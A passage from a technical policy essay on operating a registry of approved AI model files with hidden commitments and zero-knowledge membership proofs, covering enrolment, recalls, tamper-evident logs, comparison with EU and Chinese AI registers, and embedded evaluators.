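A fixed identity is useful only if the registrar puts the right commitments on its list, removes recalled ones in time and shows everyone the same list. A membership proof cannot show whether the registrar has done any of this. No published scheme covers how to run a registry with hidden entries, so the procedures for enrolment, recall and logging described here combine standard techniques from cryptography and product certification.

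### Enrolling a model

When a developer submits the model that will become entry 17, the registrar has to check that C₁₇ holds the digest of the file being tested. How hard that check is depends on where the file is during the test.

The developer can give the model file to the registrar, who hashes it, runs tests on the same copy and uses the developer's random number to check the commitment. Balan and colleagues describe how a provider can open a commitment to a regulator and still use it in zero-knowledge proofs to customers. But the registrar would then hold the weights of forty models in one place, which would be a very attractive target for thieves. Deleting each file after testing lowers the risk. If a fault turns up later, the registrar can ask for the file again and use the digest to confirm that it is the same one.

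A developer that will not let the weights leave its premises can invite inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI by readiness and rates on-site inspection as deployable now. The inspectors should bring a computer whose software they know, copy the file onto it, and hash and test that copy, because the developer's own machine could hash the submitted file but answer the test questions with a different model. They should leave the drives behind when they go. Ansari's main reservation is that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor anything continuously, but the lack of continuous monitoring matters less for enrolment, which happens once per file.

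With attested hardware, nobody has to travel, because the attested program that checks the commitment could also run the model on the registrar's questions and sign the results. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed a similar arrangement for audits, in which the developer does not share its model and the auditor does not share its test. A registrar could then reuse its questions, since the developer would never have seen them.

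However, Ansari thinks protected hardware still needs research before regulators can depend on it, and cites successful attacks on Intel's version, such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. The workshop report adds that such hardware gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because the developer has the machine in its own building at enrolment. It also works poorly with the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. For now, a registrar would probably do best to accept files from developers willing to send them and inspect the rest.

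### Updates, variants and expiry

Every update changes the model's digest and so needs a new registry entry. If forty developers each release a version a month at three levels of precision, the registrar receives 1,440 files a year. With 10,000 questions per audit, someone would have to mark 14.4 million answers a year.

The registrar can save some of this work when a variant is made from an approved file by a fixed procedure. Sable, Solberg's proof system, includes a deterministic program that converts ordinary 16-bit weights to the integer version its proofs require. The registrar can run this program itself and enrol the result without a new submission. This confirms where the variant came from, but it may still behave differently from the original. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so the two would disagree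 at about 41 positions in a 300-token answer. The registrar should therefore test both versions on fresh questions and count those that only the original answers correctly.

Urgent repairs are harder to accommodate. While a corrected model waits for approval, the deployer has to either keep using the approved model with its known fault or switch to one that can't pass the membership check. The registrar could keep a separate list of provisional entries that expire after two weeks. A hospital that wants only fully tested models would ask for proof that the model is on the main list, while one that prefers the repair would accept proof that it is on either list.

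Ordinary approvals should also expire, because audits go out of date. But if each entry has its own published expiry date, that date can help reveal which model a deployer is running. For example, if entry 17 expires on 3 March and a provider's proofs stop the same day, its customers can guess that it was running that model. Having all approvals expire on the same few dates each year makes that guess harder.

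### Recalling a model when nobody knows who runs it

To recall a model, the registrar removes its commitment and publishes a new version of the list. In the three-model registry, the commitments were 18, 8 and 3, and the deployer of model 2 had published D = 4. Removing the 8 leaves the quotients 13 and 9. The deployer doesn't know which power of h either one is, and couldn't compute it in a group of realistic size. The deployer can therefore no longer prove membership, even though nobody else knew it was running the recalled model.

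The old proof, however, remains permanently valid against the old list. The hospital must therefore insist on a proof against the current version, and must learn which version is current from someone other than the deployer. The registrar could sign a short statement every day, such as "version 12 is current on 3 March", even if nothing has changed. The deployer hashes the latest statement into its proof, and the hospital rejects any statement more than a day old. The hospital then stops accepting a recalled model's proof within about a day, and the deployer has to send each customer a new proof of about 2.6 kB daily.

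A shorter period would speed up recalls but make the registrar's reliability more important. If its signing service fails for longer than the permitted period, proofs for all forty models will fail at once. The hospital also can't tell a recall from a technical fault at the deployer, since in both cases no valid proof arrives. It needs a rule for missing proofs, such as warning doctors after one day without a valid proof and switching to a backup model after two.

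Recalling a model can also reveal who was running it. If entry 17 disappears on Tuesday and one provider stops proving on Wednesday, everyone can infer that the provider was running entry 17. If the provider had earlier proved that its successive deployment commitments held the same digest, they can also infer that it ran that model throughout the period those proofs cover. A registrar could remove an entry for a day just to see who stops proving. Removing two entries at once would leave observers with two candidates, but it would be hard to defend delaying the recall of a dangerous model until another could be removed with it. A provider with a licence for another approved model can avoid being identified by switching before its proof lapses.

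The developer might try to bring a recalled model back under a new digest, for example by reordering its neurons, and a list of banned digests would not catch it. The registrar should compare the answers of new submissions with those of the recalled model, and compare the weights too if the registrar still has the recalled model's weights.

### Showing everyone the same list

So far the registrar has been honest. A dishonest one could give different lists to different verifiers, and the proofs would not show it.

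A registry's operator could find out which of forty approved models a deployer runs by posing as a customer and presenting a list in which it has replaced half the entries with commitments to random numbers. Because commitments are hiding, the deployer cannot recognise the replacements, but it can produce a proof only if its own entry is still there. Each attempt roughly halves the number of candidates, so six attempts are enough to identify the model.

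The same trick can admit an unapproved model. The registrar, perhaps after a bribe, adds the model as a 41st entry only on the list it sends to the hospital. The deployer proves that the model is on that list, the proof verifies, and the other hospitals have no way of noticing.

A public append-only log counters both. For each version of the list, the registrar computes

headₙ = H(headₙ₋₁, listₙ),

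where H is a hash function and the head is a 32-byte value that depends on every list so far. The hospital and the deployer accept only lists whose heads appear in the log. If the registrar alters version 9 afterwards, every later head changes. If it issues two versions of list 13, their heads differ, and no later version can follow from both. The log is also small. With forty commitments of 32 bytes, a new list every day for ten years comes to about 4.7 MB.

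The registrar could still maintain two complete logs and show different hospitals different ones. To prevent this, independent witnesses have to sign each head. Suppose there are five witnesses, for example two universities, a patients' organisation and the regulators of two other countries. Each witness signs only one head per version, and hospitals accept a head only if it has at least four signatures. Two conflicting heads would need eight signatures between them, so at least three of the five witnesses would have to sign both.

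Web browsers already depend on similar logs to catch certificates that an authority should not have issued. Balan and colleagues also describe DECORAIT, a registry that stores records of where images came from on a blockchain so that people can detect tampering.

A log makes the registrar's decisions visible, but they can still be wrong. If the registrar deliberately approves a bad model, the log preserves evidence of the approval and its date. A log also doesn't show whether the entries are real. A registrar could publish the same list to everyone with 39 dummy entries and one real one, which would leave the only genuine deployer with no anonymity. An independent auditor should therefore periodically open every commitment in private and check that each holds the digest of a model with a test report.

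### What existing registers record

The European Union's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools or to manage workers. As of December 2026 there is a legal duty to register but no database. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the European Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* had already postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not change the separate article on registration, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists that duty as formally applicable from 2 August 2026.

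The database will list systems without approving them. Under *Article 71* of the Act's consolidated text, providers enter their own data and the European Commission maintains the database. Most of it will be public, with exceptions such as tests under real-world conditions. It covers the high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes. Medical devices come under different provisions, so the hospital's model might not appear in it.

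The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the contents of an entry, including the system's trade name, its purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, whether the provider has recalled it, and the expiry date of any certificate from an outside assessor. No field is specifically for a hash of the weights, but one is for "any additional unambiguous reference allowing the identification and traceability of the AI system". A provider could presumably put a digest or a commitment there without any change in the law. But each entry describes a system, so an update to the model inside may leave the entry unchanged.

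Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services on China's register by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which call an already filed model through an API or by similar means, had registered with local offices. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filing is required for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to a law firm's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), recommendation algorithms with the same capabilities have required both a filing and a security assessment since 2022, and rules from 2023 extended filing to synthetic media, including the companies that supply the technology.

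The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, which is less than a licence. Still, a service has to complete the procedure with the national regulator, so the registry is more than a list that companies fill in themselves. Unlike a hidden registry, the system requires a live application to display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. But the number is only text, so an application could display it while sending questions to another model, and a user could not tell. The Cyberspace Administration of China's announcement mentions no hash or other cryptographic identifier of weights.

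Licensing proposals mostly cover training runs above some amount of computation, not finished models. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the United States (under an order since revoked) have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. One proposal in Ansari's survey, that cloud companies refuse to deploy unlicensed models, comes close to a list of approved models. A membership proof would suit that rule well, because the cloud company needs to know that a customer's model is licensed but not which model it is. Under another proposal, chips would save hashes of the weights during training and send them to a server that the inspectors trust, but Ansari thinks this needs further research.

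| Register | What it lists | Does it approve? | Identifier of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database (planned for 2027) | high-risk AI systems | no, but it records outside certificates | none required |
| China's national filing | generative AI services | the regulator handles each filing, but it is not a licence | none in the announcement, only a name and number |
| China's local registration | applications that call a filed model | no separate approval of the model | none in the announcement, only a name and number |
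| Proposed compute licences | training runs above a threshold | yes | usually none |
| The hospital's registry | approved model files | yes, after testing | a commitment to the digest |

A registry of digests would close some loopholes in compute thresholds. Ansari lists four ways around them: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a model after training, and spending more computation when the model answers. The first three produce new weights, which would need a new registry entry. The last leaves the digest unchanged, so the registrar would have to limit it through the conditions of approval.

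### Proofs in domestic rules and international agreements

Proofs would appeal to a domestic regulator mainly because they scale. Inspectors cannot monitor 955 applications, but each application's customers could check proofs themselves, at any hour and without learning trade secrets. According to the AViD workshop report, outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how developers build their models, and better technical tools could help with both.

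A law requiring such proofs today would be premature. Balan and colleagues found no common infrastructure for distributing zero-knowledge proofs outside particular ecosystems such as blockchains, whereas digital signatures have long had one in the certificates that websites use. Regulators are also still working out what standards models should meet to be approved. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. Until a registrar has a standard for the behaviour it cares about, a proof of membership would show that a model was approved, but not clearly what the approval meant.

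Hidden entries would be more valuable in an international agreement. A government might agree that its ministries will run only models from a jointly approved list, but it would be unlikely to tell a rival which one they run. It would also have reason to distrust the rival's computers. The workshop report warns that signed statements from trusted hardware are probably not enough on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre. A zero-knowledge proof can be checked without trusting the chips that produced it. The governments could also act as witnesses to the registry's log, so that none of them could show the others a false list.

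But a registry proof covers only the models that a state chooses to show. Inspectors would have to search for secret models in other data centres, using measurements of power use and similar physical signs. An agreement to slow down AI development would also depend mainly on evidence about training. Ansari finds that the tools most needed for this, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that the chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari therefore proposes aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. A registry could have a place in such an agreement, though probably a small one.

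### People with access

The main alternative is to put independent experts inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them, a power it had over METR's October review. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

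People in this position can discover problems that nobody has stated formally. They can read incident reports, ask engineers why a monitoring system missed something, and notice that a documented safeguard was never put in place. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from examples that the public never saw, and no proof about weights would have revealed those examples. This kind of access is plainly better than cryptography for judging whether a model deserves a place on a registry.

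Giving evaluators access is worse than a proof at showing a hospital which model answered a question this morning. The hospital would have to trust the evaluators, who cannot watch every server. Evaluators are also scarce, and placing six at each of forty developers would take 240. Both arrangements also rest on agreements with the companies under examination, and those companies could narrow the access later. Regulators can compel more access. In the EU, Regulation 2026/1744 specifies how the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, may demand information and inspect premises. A registrar could have experts with access decide on approval, then use proofs to check that the approved model is still in service.

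### Small developers and open-weight models

Audit costs would weigh most heavily on small firms. A clinician who needs two minutes to mark an answer would spend 333 hours on a 10,000-question audit, about eight weeks of full-time work. A large developer could easily afford this, but a start-up with ten customers might leave the market. The European Union faced the same problem with the AI Act as a whole. In its 2026 amendments, it acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected, extended simplified quality management to all small and medium-sized companies, and shortened the registration form for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk. A registrar could help small firms by charging according to revenue, paying for the first audit, or providing free software for the proofs. Lowering the test standard for them would be a mistake, because if entries were hidden, a hospital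 could not tell whether its model had been tested less thoroughly.

The developer of an open-weight model may have no interest in applying to the registry. A company that wants to use the model could enrol it instead, but could then keep competitors out by withholding the random number they need for their proofs. The registrar can avoid this by enrolling the model once and publishing the digest and the random number. Anyone could then see which entry belongs to the open model, but a deployer's fresh commitment would still hide which entry the deployer uses.

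Once the random number is public, any company could prove membership through the open model's entry, as with a list of plain digests. This includes a developer whose own model failed the audit. If the list has even one such entry, a membership proof over the whole list shows almost nothing about the company that sends it, unless there is separate evidence of use.
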